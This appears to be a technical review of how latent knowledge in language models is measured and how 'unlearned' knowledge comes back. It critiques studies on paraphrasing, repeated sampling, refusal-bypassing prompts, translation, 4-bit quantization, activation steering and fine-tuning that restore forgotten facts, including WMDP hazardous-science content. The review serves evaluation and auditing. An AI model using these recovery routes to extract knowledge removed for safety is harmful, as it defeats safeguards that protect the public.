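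However, part of the gap comes from the definitions. Suppose a model passed each of the six questions about a fact with probability 0.85, independently, so that the article's text made no difference. It would pass at least one of two questions for 98% of facts and all four of the others for 52%. Real answers to similar questions tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the built-in gap smaller, but there is no reason to think it disappears.

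The same arithmetic affects what the study found about rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-read fifth of articles and 94.5% from the least-read fifth, a gap of five points. Among encoded facts, it recalled 85% from the first group and 63% from the second, a gap of 21. The larger gap in recall doesn't necessarily mean that rarity mainly harms recall. If a model passed each question independently, and its chance of passing fell from 95% to 88%, its "encoded" score would fall by about one point and its "known" score by 21.

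Direct and reverse questions make a fairer comparison, because each score requires two passes out of two. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%. In multiple-choice form the reverse questions were no harder, and nine of the 13 models found them easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. It seems at least as likely that the multiple-choice format lets the models use the fact forwards. Once the options include "Love and Money", a model can check whether that band's bassist was Bobby Paterson. This requires no link from Paterson to the band, so an auditor can't infer one from the correct choice.

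### What reasoning brings out

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but didn't know directly, a large effect for questions that need no deduction. These models also became more consistent, so the gain didn't come simply from more varied answers including a right one by chance. More variety wouldn't make a model right seven times out of eight. Three of the Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, became more likely to give at least one right answer in eight attempts but less likely to be right nearly every time. An auditor who reports a result "with reasoning" should therefore say whether the model was trained to reason or only prompted to.

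A model might also infer the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues think this is the less likely explanation, partly because reasoning recovered fewer than 20% of the facts that models had not encoded. But they accept that one would partly expect this pattern from inference too, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the facts needed to infer it.

Reasoning can also affect whether a model uses a fact it can state. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each river. The models chose correctly considerably less often than they would have if they had followed the lengths they gave. Their choices depended heavily on which river the question named first, and somewhat on which was more famous. For the smallest models, surface cues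 like these predicted the choice better than the models' own numbers did. When the prompt made the models reason first, their choices agreed with their numbers more often. An audit that used only comparison questions would therefore have underestimated which facts the models could state.

### Storage or clues

The encoding test in WikiProfile gives the model a passage of about 100 words. The passage might help the model recall a stored fact by recreating the conditions under which the model learned it, but it might also help the model guess. For example, the passage about Love and Money gives the city, the year, the style of music and the names of three other members, which all narrow down who the bassist could be.

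Calderon and colleagues took several precautions against guessing. The answer never appears in the passage, the pipeline rejected facts that a reader could guess from the text, and the models had to answer without reasoning, which leaves less room for inference. These precautions work well when the answer is Bobby Paterson, because knowing that a band came from Glasgow in 1985 isn't enough to guess his name. They work less well when the answer is a place or a language, because a well-informed guesser has fewer candidates. Also, a fact that one language model judges "non-guessable" may be guessable for a stronger model.

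The smallest Gemma 3 model was given the same passages and encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't reveal the answers to every model. But it is a poor control for Gemini 3 Pro, which can infer far more from a clue. An experimenter could approximate an equally capable control by writing passages in the same style about events after a model's training ended and measuring how often the model completed them correctly. Calderon and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Without it, "95% encoded" means that the model produced 95% of the facts when it had the passage, and an unknown part of that result is due to the passage itself.

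A model's correct guess matters more to an auditor checking whether unlearning removed a particular document than to an evaluator of dangerous capabilities, because the auditor could mistake the guess for evidence that the model still retains the document's content.

### Right on any wording, right on every wording

WikiProfile has only two wordings of each question in each direction. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, generated more wordings, about eight per question on one of their four tests. They used one language model to write the paraphrases, then discarded any that were too close to the original or failed either of two automatic checks for a change of meaning. Human annotators agreed with the checks on 92–98% of a sample of about 1,250 pairs. The 13 models always took the most likely token, so randomness in sampling couldn't explain any difference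 between answers.

Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. Qwen3 1.7B, a small model, got the same score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from the original wordings as from a majority vote over the paraphrases. Yet the two verdicts differed for 23% of the questions, with the model gaining as many correct answers as it lost.

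The methods Calderon and colleagues used explain why they found no significant effect of wording in any of their 104 tests. They compared overall success rates, in which gains and losses on individual questions cancel out. They also judged each question by the majority of eight sampled answers, which smooths over close calls. By contrast, if the right answer has a probability of 51% under one wording and 49% under another, a program that always takes the most likely answer may be right under the first and wrong under the second, although the probability has barely changed.

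Faghih and colleagues report how often each model was right on at least one wording and how often it was right on all of them. Some of their results, including those for SimpleQA, a test of short and difficult factual questions, are:

| Model and test | Original wording | Any wording | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38% | 49% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 20% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76% | 86% | 59% |
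| Qwen3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65% | 76% | 44% |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 82% | 88% | 70% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, TruthfulQA | 20% | 43% | 9% |

GPT-4.1 "knows" either a quarter or a half of the answers in SimpleQA, depending on how many wordings of a question it must answer correctly. Faghih and colleagues treat the score that requires only one wording to succeed as an approximate upper limit on the model's latent knowledge. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) is more cautious about a similar pattern, in which a model answers the original question correctly but a paraphrase incorrectly. It suggests that the model may have the fact but be unable to give it consistently.

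A model can also do better on a question's original wording because it saw the test during training. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, paraphrased 100 public multiple-choice questions and found that six models' accuracy fell by 5 points on average. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 9 points and, with so few questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. Faghih and colleagues point out that models often fail on the original question and succeed on a paraphrase, which memorised test questions wouldn't explain.

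### Correcting for guesses

Adding wordings can raise the any-wording score but never lower it, even if the model knows nothing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 1/4 chance of being right on any one try. If it guesses independently on each of five wordings, it has a 1 − (3/4)^5, or 76%, chance of being right at least once and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right on all five.

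An auditor can correct for this. Let *c* be the guesser's chance of at least one success, here 0.763, and *s* the share of questions to which the model really knows the answer. If the model always gets those right at least once and guesses on the rest, its any-wording score is A = s + (1 − s)·c, which gives

s = (A − c) / (1 − c)

A score of 80% then corresponds to knowing about 16% of the answers. Real models tend to repeat the same guess under different wordings, so the correction should usually be smaller, but an uncorrected score of this kind is still nearly useless on multiple-choice questions.

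Faghih and colleagues had models answer in their own words and argue that this makes lucky guesses negligible, since a question about a capital city, for example, has thousands of possible answers. Their SimpleQA results mostly support this. Qwen3 1.7B with reasoning answered nearly 80% of the original questions but got only 1% of all the original questions right. Trying every wording raised that to 5%. A stronger model makes better guesses, but the comparison with Qwen3 suggests that guessing accounts for less than half of GPT-4.1's 11-point gain.

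The argument fails for TruthfulQA because many of its questions set a popular myth against the truth, which leaves a model few plausible answers to choose between. Qwen3 0.6B answered just 0.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly on at least one wording, but 43% of TruthfulQA questions. It's hard to believe that such a small model has that much latent knowledge about misconceptions and almost none about anything else.

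A paraphrase can also change whether a model attempts an answer. GPT-4o declined to answer more than half of the original SimpleQA questions, so some of its gain may come from wordings that led it to answer more often. When the same study had models paraphrase each question themselves before answering, GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, but its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%.

### Choosing the best-scoring wording

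Paraphrasing the answers instead of the questions raises the selection problem in a purer form. Many multiple-choice tests compute the probability that a model gives to the text of each option and take the highest as its choice. A model may then lose a point because the right option uses an unfamiliar phrase. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, propose a method called ParaEval, which gives each option up to six wordings and scores it by the best of them:

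score of option *i* = maximum over its wordings *j* of log P(wording *j* | question)

In one experiment, researchers used the best-scoring wording for the correct option only and left the wrong options unchanged. Accuracy on school science questions rose by about 8 points for a model with 1 billion weights and by about 14 points for larger models. The researchers conclude that a substantial fraction of the errors under standard scoring come from mismatched phrasing.

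That conclusion is too strong, because the procedure would raise the accuracy of even a model that knew nothing. Suppose every wording received a random score. The correct option would have six scores and the three wrong options one each, so the correct option would have the highest score two times out of three, compared with one in four on the original test. In practice, wordings of the same answer get similar scores, which limits the effect, but the procedure still favors the correct option.

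ParaEval avoids this by also choosing the best wording for the wrong options, which removes nearly all of the gain of 8 to 14 points. For the 1-billion-weight English model on the easier science questions, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.5%. In one run, 102 answers changed from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. Janeiro and colleagues suggest that some wrong options had been easy to reject because they were badly phrased. On the harder science questions, ParaEval raised scores by one to three points.

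ParaEval works better for comparing models, which is what it was mainly designed to do. Its inventors trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so the two should know much the same things. Standard scoring put the English model 2.3 points ahead on the easier science questions, and ParaEval reduced that gap to 0.3. When the models had to write out their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%, which supports the view that the original gap came largely from phrasing.

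### No success in a thousand samples

A sampled answer can differ between runs even when the wording is fixed. Eight samples per question are enough to tell whether a model *usually* gives the right answer, which is what WikiProfile measures. They are a poor test of whether it ever does, because if the right answer comes up one time in ten, eight samples will miss it 43% of the time.

Suppose an auditor draws *n* independent samples and none contains the answer. If each sample has a probability *p* of success, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

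(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a model fails every attempt, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 31% after eight attempts and about 0.3% after 1,000. A model with a success rate above the bound would succeed at least once in more than 95% of runs of that length.

A rate below 0.3% can still matter. At 0.1%, a million queries would produce about 1,000 successes, yet an auditor who drew 1,000 samples would have a 37% chance of seeing none. An auditor would need about three million samples without a success to show, with the same confidence, that a million queries would produce fewer than one success on average. Those 1,000 successes are useful only if somebody can recognise them. A person can check a password by trying it, but can't easily tell the right name from hundreds of thousands of wrong ones.

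The bound also holds only for the prompt and sampling rule the auditor used. Most programs have a setting called temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives the right one-word answer a probability of 1% and a wrong one 99%. At temperature 0.5, with the same weights and prompt, the right answer's probability falls to about 0.01%. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token, so running it 1,000 times amounts to a single sample.

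Spreading the samples over many prompts doesn't remove this limit. An auditor who tries 1,000 randomly chosen prompts once each, without success, can bound the average success rate across the collection they were drawn from at 0.3%. But if one in every thousand prompts in that collection worked every time, the auditor would still have a 37% chance of missing all of them. An attacker who found such a prompt would have no reason to use the others. Repeated sampling does sometimes draw supposedly unlearned material out of a model, but more samples won't always help. A probe can rank an answer first even when the model never produces that answer in sampling.

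When a model answers correctly in very few samples, the result needs the same correction for guessing as when it succeeds on one wording out of many. If the question asks for a year in the twentieth century, random guessing is right 1% of the time, so a model that is right in 0.1% of samples is doing worse than chance. But if the answer is an unusual surname that a comparable model without the fact would almost never produce, a 0.1% success rate would be good evidence that the model had learned the fact.

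## How unlearned knowledge comes back

Some elicitation methods may still recover facts that a developer has trained a model to stop producing. The training objective helps explain which methods succeed.

### What the unlearning objectives change

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses ordinary training by making the forget set less probable. In the notation of Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, it minimises

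the average over the forget set of log π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the text *y* after the prompt *x*. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the objective never tells the training to stop. It keeps pushing after the text has become wildly improbable, and the model's other abilities tend to go with it.

Gradient difference adds a term to preserve performance on the retain set. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, write the method as minimising L(Dr) − L(Df), where L is the ordinary training loss and Dr and Df are again the retain and forget sets. Some developers instead use a retain term that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

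Negative preference optimization (NPO) builds a brake into the forget term. Let π₀ be the original model and let r = log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], which is zero at the start and becomes negative as the text becomes less likely. NPO minimises the average of

−(2/β) · log σ(−βr), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The push on each text is then 2σ(βr) times as strong as under gradient ascent, so the two methods start out equally strong. With β = 0.1, a common choice, NPO's push falls to about 1% of its initial strength by the time a 20-token answer reaches r = −50, where each token is about 12 times less likely on average.

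Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of output probabilities. As Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, describe it, the developer picks a layer and a fixed random vector *u*, then minimises

‖h(x) − c·u‖² on the forget set + α·‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² on the retain set

Here h(x) is the hidden state at that layer, h₀(x) is the original model's hidden state, *c* sets the size of the random vector, and α sets the weight on retention. Text about a forgotten subject now produces something close to noise at the chosen layer, and the later layers receive this as input.

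All four methods change weights without locating the ones that hold a fact. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO make certain sentences less likely, and RMU disrupts the processing of certain texts. Di Gennaro and colleagues add that objectives like the first three specify only what should become less likely, not what the model should do instead. A model can satisfy them by giving a different answer, by spreading its probability over many answers, or by no longer writing sensible text.

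### What three benchmarks count as forgetting

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Experimenters train a model on all of the authors and then try to make it forget a few. Because the authors don't exist, experimenters can also train a reference model that has never been exposed to those few. TOFU's main measure of forgetting is a statistical test of how closely the unlearned model resembles this reference model.

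MUSE uses real text, with BBC news articles in one version and the Harry Potter novels in the other. It measures how well a model continues passages word for word, how well it answers questions about them, and whether an observer can tell from its probabilities that it trained on them. The first two scores measure how much the model's words overlap with the correct ones, and lower scores count as better. A fourth score measures what the model still knows about the retain set.

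WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model counts as having forgotten this material if its accuracy on these questions is low while its accuracy on a general test stays high. Unlike the other two benchmarks, WMDP has no reference model, because nobody has retrained the models it is used on with the relevant science left out of the training data.

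The lowest score after unlearning isn't always the best one. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports MUSE results in which the original model scored 63.9 on questions about the news articles and a reference model that had never read them scored 33.1. The reference model scored above 0 because some answers are guessable and some words overlap by chance. Plain gradient ascent lowered the score to 0, but it also lowered the score on the retain set from 55.2 to 0, so the model had lost the ability to answer anything.

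### Worked examples and new wordings

Doshi and Stickland tried to remove biology knowledge from two chat models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, with a forget set they scraped from Wikipedia. They used two methods, RMU and LLMU. Their version of LLMU combined gradient ascent with a retain term. On multiple-choice questions about anatomy, genetics, nutrition and similar subjects, the models' accuracy fell from 65–70% to 7–14%.

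Those scores are well below the 25% that random guessing would give, so the models often gave no valid answer. Doshi and Stickland then put five answered questions on another subject before each biology question, or rewrote the question as a poem, in another language, or without technical terms. Adding five chemistry questions raised the score of the Llama model unlearned with LLMU from 12% to 40%.

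Most of that gain came from answering more often. Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on just the questions a model answered, and dividing overall accuracy by that figure gives the share it attempted. The Llama model attempted about 20% of the questions without the chemistry examples and 62% with them, while its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 57% to 64%. The examples seem to have overcome a tendency not to answer, much as switching from stories to short questions got the Harry Potter model to use names it had learned to avoid.

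The paper's largest relative gain, a 1,750% increase on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, is much weaker evidence. Overall accuracy rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below chance, and accuracy on the questions the model answered fell slightly, from 51% to 47%. Doshi and Stickland also report the best result from many prompts, which favours prompts that scored well by luck.

They conclude that unlearning teaches a model a filter that makes it refuse. That fits LLMU better than RMU. The Zephyr model unlearned with RMU was no longer refusing when the questions were translated, the most effective rewording for it. It attempted about 95% of the biology questions but answered only 31% of those correctly, little better than guessing. A model of this size might do badly in that language anyway, and the published comparison doesn't include the original model's score in that language. An auditor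 limited to prompts could reasonably have decided that RMU had removed most of the model's biology knowledge.

### Repeated sampling

Many tests of unlearning always take the most likely token, so they see one answer per question. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, propose sampling *k* answers and keeping the one that reveals most:

leak@k = the expected value of max(S₁, …, S_k)

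where each S scores one answer from 0 (reveals nothing) to 1 (reveals the fact). To estimate it, they draw *n* = 200 answers. If the score is simply right or wrong and *c* of the answers are right, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This is the share of all groups of *k* answers that contain at least one right one. For a question with two right answers out of 200, leak@1 is 0.01 and leak@128 is 0.87.

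A model may give the first token of the right answer a low probability but, once that token is in place, give the rest a high probability. Always taking the most likely token misses this answer. Sampling sometimes picks the right first token, and the model is then likely to complete the answer.

On TOFU, leakage rose steeply with the number of samples for nearly every model, including the one that had nothing to leak:

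| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Reference, never trained on the forget set | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| Unlearned with RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude from such results that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but the reference model makes that hard to accept as it stands. It was never trained on the authors in the forget set, yet it got most of the answers right in 128 attempts. In one of the paper's examples from MUSE, the model must say which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer is 669. The reference model was not trained on the article, but one of its 64 sampled answers was 669, which is not hard to guess from 666.

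A fairer measure is how far unlearning moved the model from the original towards the reference. NPO covered 69% of that distance when judged on one sample and 53% when judged on 128. Repeated sampling therefore exposed some knowledge that a single sample missed, but far less than the rise from 0.206 to 0.745 suggests. BLUR-NPO leaked less than the reference model both with one sample and with 128, so these figures provide no evidence that it retained anything.

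Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, a method that repeatedly samples the model's answers during unlearning and adds the revealing ones to the forget set. Its score of 0.041 is excellent if the aim is to keep the model from giving the answers. But a model that had never heard of the authors it was asked about would have guessed many more answers correctly, so this one has probably learned to avoid the right answers, which is useful but not the same as no longer knowing them.

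Besides temperature, many programs have a setting called top-p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of *p*. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with more samples, even at temperature 1. If the right first token is outside the permitted group, the model can't produce it however many samples are drawn.

### Rounding the weights

Developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits so that it fits on cheaper hardware. This is called quantization. In the simplest version, which Zhang and colleagues describe, the program takes a block of weights and rounds each weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

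Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where *N* is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8. With 4 bits the step is 0.8/8 = 0.1, and with 8 bits it is 0.8/128 = 0.00625. Now suppose unlearning moves one weight in the block from 0.32 to 0.34:

| Precision | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 8 bits | 0.31875 | 0.3375 |
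| 4 bits | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Rounding has erased the change of 0.02, which is less than half the 4-bit step. A change that small can survive rounding if it crosses a midpoint between two rounded values. If the weight had moved from 0.34 to 0.36, it would have crossed the midpoint at 0.35, and its rounded value would have changed from 0.3 to 0.4. For a weight at a random position, the chance that a small change crosses a midpoint is the size of the change divided by the step, which is 20% here.

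In real models the chance is much lower, because developers keep the weight changes small to protect the model's other abilities. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, compared a model with 7 billion weights before and after unlearning by gradient difference on the MUSE news articles. Unlearning changed the weights by an average of 0.00003, while the 4-bit step was 0.268, so a typical change would survive rounding about once in 9,000 cases. After 4-bit rounding, more than 99.9% of the weights were the same in both models.

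Zhang and colleagues measured how rounding a model's weights affects unlearning. They unlearned the MUSE news articles and novels with gradient ascent and NPO, each with and without a retain term. With a retain term, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, but 83% after rounding to 4 bits. In the clearest case, a model unlearned on the Harry Potter novels by gradient ascent with a retain term scored 13.0 on word-for-word continuation before rounding and 75.6 after. After the same rounding, the original model scored 85.3 and the reference model 13.6.

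This is strong evidence that the text was still in the weights, because rounding doesn't add text. The models' scores on the retain set usually rose as well, which makes sense if rounding undid the side effects of unlearning along with the forgetting. A developer who audits the full-precision model but ships a 4-bit version can therefore miss knowledge that is recoverable from the shipped model.

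The mechanism isn't fully clear. Rounding to 8 bits changed the unlearned models' scores very little, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the smaller step. But Mishra and Mehreen found that about 99% of the weights coincided even at 8 bits. If only the share of coinciding weights mattered, 8-bit rounding should also have restored much of the unlearned knowledge. The remaining 1% of 7 billion weights is 70 million, which may be enough to keep the unlearning in place. Practical rounding programs also tend to set the step separately for small blocks of weights, which makes it smaller than in Mishra and Mehreen's calculation.

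Larger weight changes should survive rounding, so Zhang and colleagues tried making them in selected parts of the model. One model's word-for-word score stayed at about 16 after rounding. The forgetting also survived rounding in another model, but that model's score on a general trivia test fell to zero. Mishra and Mehreen instead added a penalty for outputs that stay too close to the original model's. This didn't help on the news articles. After 4-bit rounding, the word-for-word score was 24.4 without the penalty and between 24.2 and 37.0 with it.

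### Other languages and shifted activations

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught a model about the dataset's 200 authors in one language, made it unlearn two of them in the same or another language, and then asked about those two in all five languages. The unlearning method trained the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know" to the right answer. A separate model judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer, and these judgements gave a score out of 100.

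Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 93 in English after learning about the authors in English. Unlearning in English lowered the score to 3, but unlearning in Chinese lowered it only to 86. When the model learned about the authors in German and unlearned them in English, it scored 3 in English but 49 in German. An auditor who asked questions only in the language used for unlearning would have thought the unlearning had almost completely succeeded.

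The German answers had never fully gone, so this was not knowledge coming back. The opposite order, in which the model learned and unlearned in English and was then tested in other languages, is closer to a way of recovering knowledge, but changing the language achieved little. The model scored between 4 and 10 in the other four languages after unlearning. It had scored only 10 to 15 in them before, so there was little to recover this way.

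A model can score low in a second language because it has trouble expressing the answer. Before any unlearning, the model that had learned about the authors in English scored 11 on German questions when it answered in German, and telling it to answer in English raised the score by 61 points. Xiang and colleagues infer that the model turns questions in different languages into similar activations, and that the difficulty arises in the later layers, where it produces words. They also found that unlearning changed activations mainly in the later layers.

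That suggested a way to reverse the unlearning without training the model again. They took the model from before the unlearning and made it forget a *different* set of authors. The average difference in activations between these two models, for the same English questions, gave a direction *g* at each layer that seemed to represent unlearning in general. They then went back to the first unlearned model and, while it processed questions about the authors it was supposed to have forgotten, replaced the hidden state *h* at a few layers with

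h − α‖h‖·g

where α sets the strength of the shift. This recovered about 50% of the lost score in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma2-9B, a model from Google. Random directions of the same size recovered much less.

The experimenters computed the direction from data about other authors, so it can't have contained the missing answers, and the shift didn't change the weights. The result is therefore good evidence that much of the knowledge remained. The percentages are upper bounds, because the experimenters chose the strength of the shift and the number of layers by testing what worked best on the forgotten questions. The method is less worrying as an attack than it sounds, because computing the direction requires the model from before the unlearning, and anyone who has that model can ask it directly.

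### Brief further training

Doshi and Stickland also fine-tuned their unlearned biology models on generic web text. Accuracy on the biology questions returned to 60–71%, compared with 65–70% for the original models. The Zephyr model unlearned by RMU rose to 60%, from only 30% with the best prompt before fine-tuning. Results on WMDP were similar. A small sample of web text is unlikely to contain the answers to these biology questions, but a control is still needed to rule out that fine-tuning retaught the knowledge rather than recovered it.

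One explanation is that the unlearning made only a shallow change, which any ordinary training tends to undo. The low learning rates that leave models vulnerable to rounding would also leave them vulnerable to further training.

### When rounding restores nothing

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, got a very different result from rounding. They gave Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, 100 successive requests to forget scientific abstracts and computer code, each carried out by plain gradient ascent. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero. They then tried several routes of return on the same model:

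| Route | Accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.00% |
| Five examples from the forget set in the prompt | 0.01% |
| Reworded inputs | 0.03% |
| A prompt designed to defeat refusals | 0.03% |
| Further training on the forget set | 78.2% |

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* concludes from this comparison that only further training reliably restores forgotten knowledge, but Zhang and colleagues had found that rounding alone restored most of it.

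Much of the conflict comes from differences in the unlearning methods. Zhang and colleagues report the 83% for methods with a retain term, which keep the weights close to the original. Their models unlearned by plain gradient ascent scored zero before and after rounding, as did Yi-6B, so the two studies agree on the one method they share. Xu and colleagues didn't test rounding on a model that had forgotten its target and kept its other abilities, so their table can't support a general claim about rounding.

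The Yi-6B model had probably lost far more than the forget set. In a run with a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the model solved none of the problems on a test of school arithmetic. A prompt can't recover much from a model in that state, but rounding the weights sometimes can. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with the news articles, NPO without a retain term also brought every knowledge score to zero, and 4-bit rounding then raised the score on the forgotten articles to 25 and the score on the retain set to 28. NPO's updates shrink as the model forgets, so it may have changed the weights less than gradient ascent did. Neither paper reports the weight changes needed to check this.

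An auditor who used only rounding would have failed most of Zhang and colleagues' models and passed Yi-6B. One who used only prompts would also have passed Yi-6B, and might have passed the Zephyr model that later regained its knowledge of biology. One who only retrained Yi-6B on the forget set would have concluded that the knowledge was there all along, although the retraining supplied the text being tested.

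Even within further training, the verdict depends on the data and the amount. Xu and colleagues retrained the same Yi-6B model on different texts, with the quantity given as a share of the forget set's size:

| Training text | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 67.3% | 75.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| Retain set | 0.05% | 11.2% | 45.2% | 75.9% |
| Unrelated text | 0.02% | 6.5% | 38.8% | 65.7% |

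Further training on unrelated text restored most of the model's accuracy, but an auditor who stopped after a small amount would have reported that it restored nothing. For abstracts and code, though, accuracy presumably counts correctly predicted tokens, many of which require only a general command of English or of a programming language. A model that regained its fluency would regain that part of the score without remembering any of the abstracts.

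Further training can also fail to restore unlearned knowledge for opposite reasons. After 100 rounds of gradient ascent at a higher learning rate, retraining Yi-6B on the whole forget set brought accuracy back to only 2%, but accuracy on the retain set was no better, so the model was ruined. A more selective method, which changed only the most influential weights, reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the retain set had fallen by 14 points, a real loss but far from a collapse. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and "seemingly" is needed because they report no retraining of this model on the forget set, which had restored accuracy fastest everywhere else.

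## Telling recovery from reteaching

Yi-6B regained accuracy when it was retrained on the forget set, but this doesn't establish how much of the gain was recovery of knowledge still in the weights and how much was reteaching. Retraining on other text about the same subject has the same problem, because that text may state the answer in different words or give enough clues to infer it.

### What removal would mean

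*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removing a fact as making a model's final weights independent of that fact. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has completely unlearned the year, nobody can tell from its final weights whether its training documents came from our history or from one in which the organization was founded in 1949 and every document said so. The weights may still vary because training involves chance, but the variation must not depend on the year.

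Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal then means

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If the two years are equally likely beforehand, Y carries 1 bit of uncertainty. If somebody could study the weights and name the right year 90% of the time, the weights would hold at least 0.53 bits about it. The mutual information is zero only if no possible study of the weights does better than a coin toss.

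This standard is very demanding because it sets no limit on the observer's computing power. Weights would fail it even if the model remembered only that the organisation turned 75 in 2023. Deeb and Roger therefore apply the definition only to facts that nobody could realistically guess from the model's other knowledge.

An auditor also can't check the definition directly, because it compares weights from two training histories and the auditor has only one set of weights. A practical test has to look for signs that the answer is already in the weights without putting it there.

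### Train on some facts, test the others

Deeb and Roger's test uses a large set of unrelated facts. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help date the release of Pac-Man. The developer makes the model unlearn all of them. The auditor then splits the facts at random into two groups, T and V, retrains the model on T and measures its accuracy on V. If the unlearning mainly taught the model to hide facts of this kind, retraining on T may undo the hiding for V as well. Because T doesn't contain the answers to V, those answers must come from the weights.

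They built four sets of four-option questions:

- *Years* asks when events of the twentieth century happened.
- *MMLU*, a general test of academic subjects, has 58 parts, which they grouped into ten categories with little in common.
- *WMDP-Deduped* keeps 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, after they filtered out questions that seemed to rely on the same information.
- *Random Birthdays* pairs invented names with random years of birth. No model could know these, so they first fine-tuned the model on them.

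The researchers tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU, and training on false versions of each fact. They unlearned the facts as ordinary sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a change of format wouldn't by itself make the unlearning look successful. Each run used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing, and they ran everything on two splits. In the main comparison, they allowed each method to lower accuracy on retained material by at most 5%.

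To report the results, they divide one accuracy by another:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with multiple-choice questions might help any model. For the three sets of facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. Even when RMU was applied to *Years* so heavily that accuracy on retained material dropped to 25%, accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after retraining.

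However, the ratio overstates recovery, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scores 60%, a model that guesses has a "recovery rate" of 25/60, or 42%. It is better to subtract chance from both scores:

corrected recovery = (unlearned − 25%) / (original − 25%)

With an original score of 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scored 52.8%, and the corrected figure is 79%. The main result still holds after the correction, but "88% of the knowledge" is the wrong description.

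### When retraining brings nothing back

For the invented birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on false facts had rates below 35%. As a control, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best score on V was 31.2%. If the original model got nearly all of the birthdays right, a recovery rate of 35% would mean an accuracy of about 35%, only slightly above the control's. These two methods may well have removed nearly all of the model's knowledge of the birthdays.

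Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, so that later training can easily reverse it, but they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. If they are right, benchmarks built on invented facts, such as TOFU, make unlearning look more robust than it would be for facts from pretraining.

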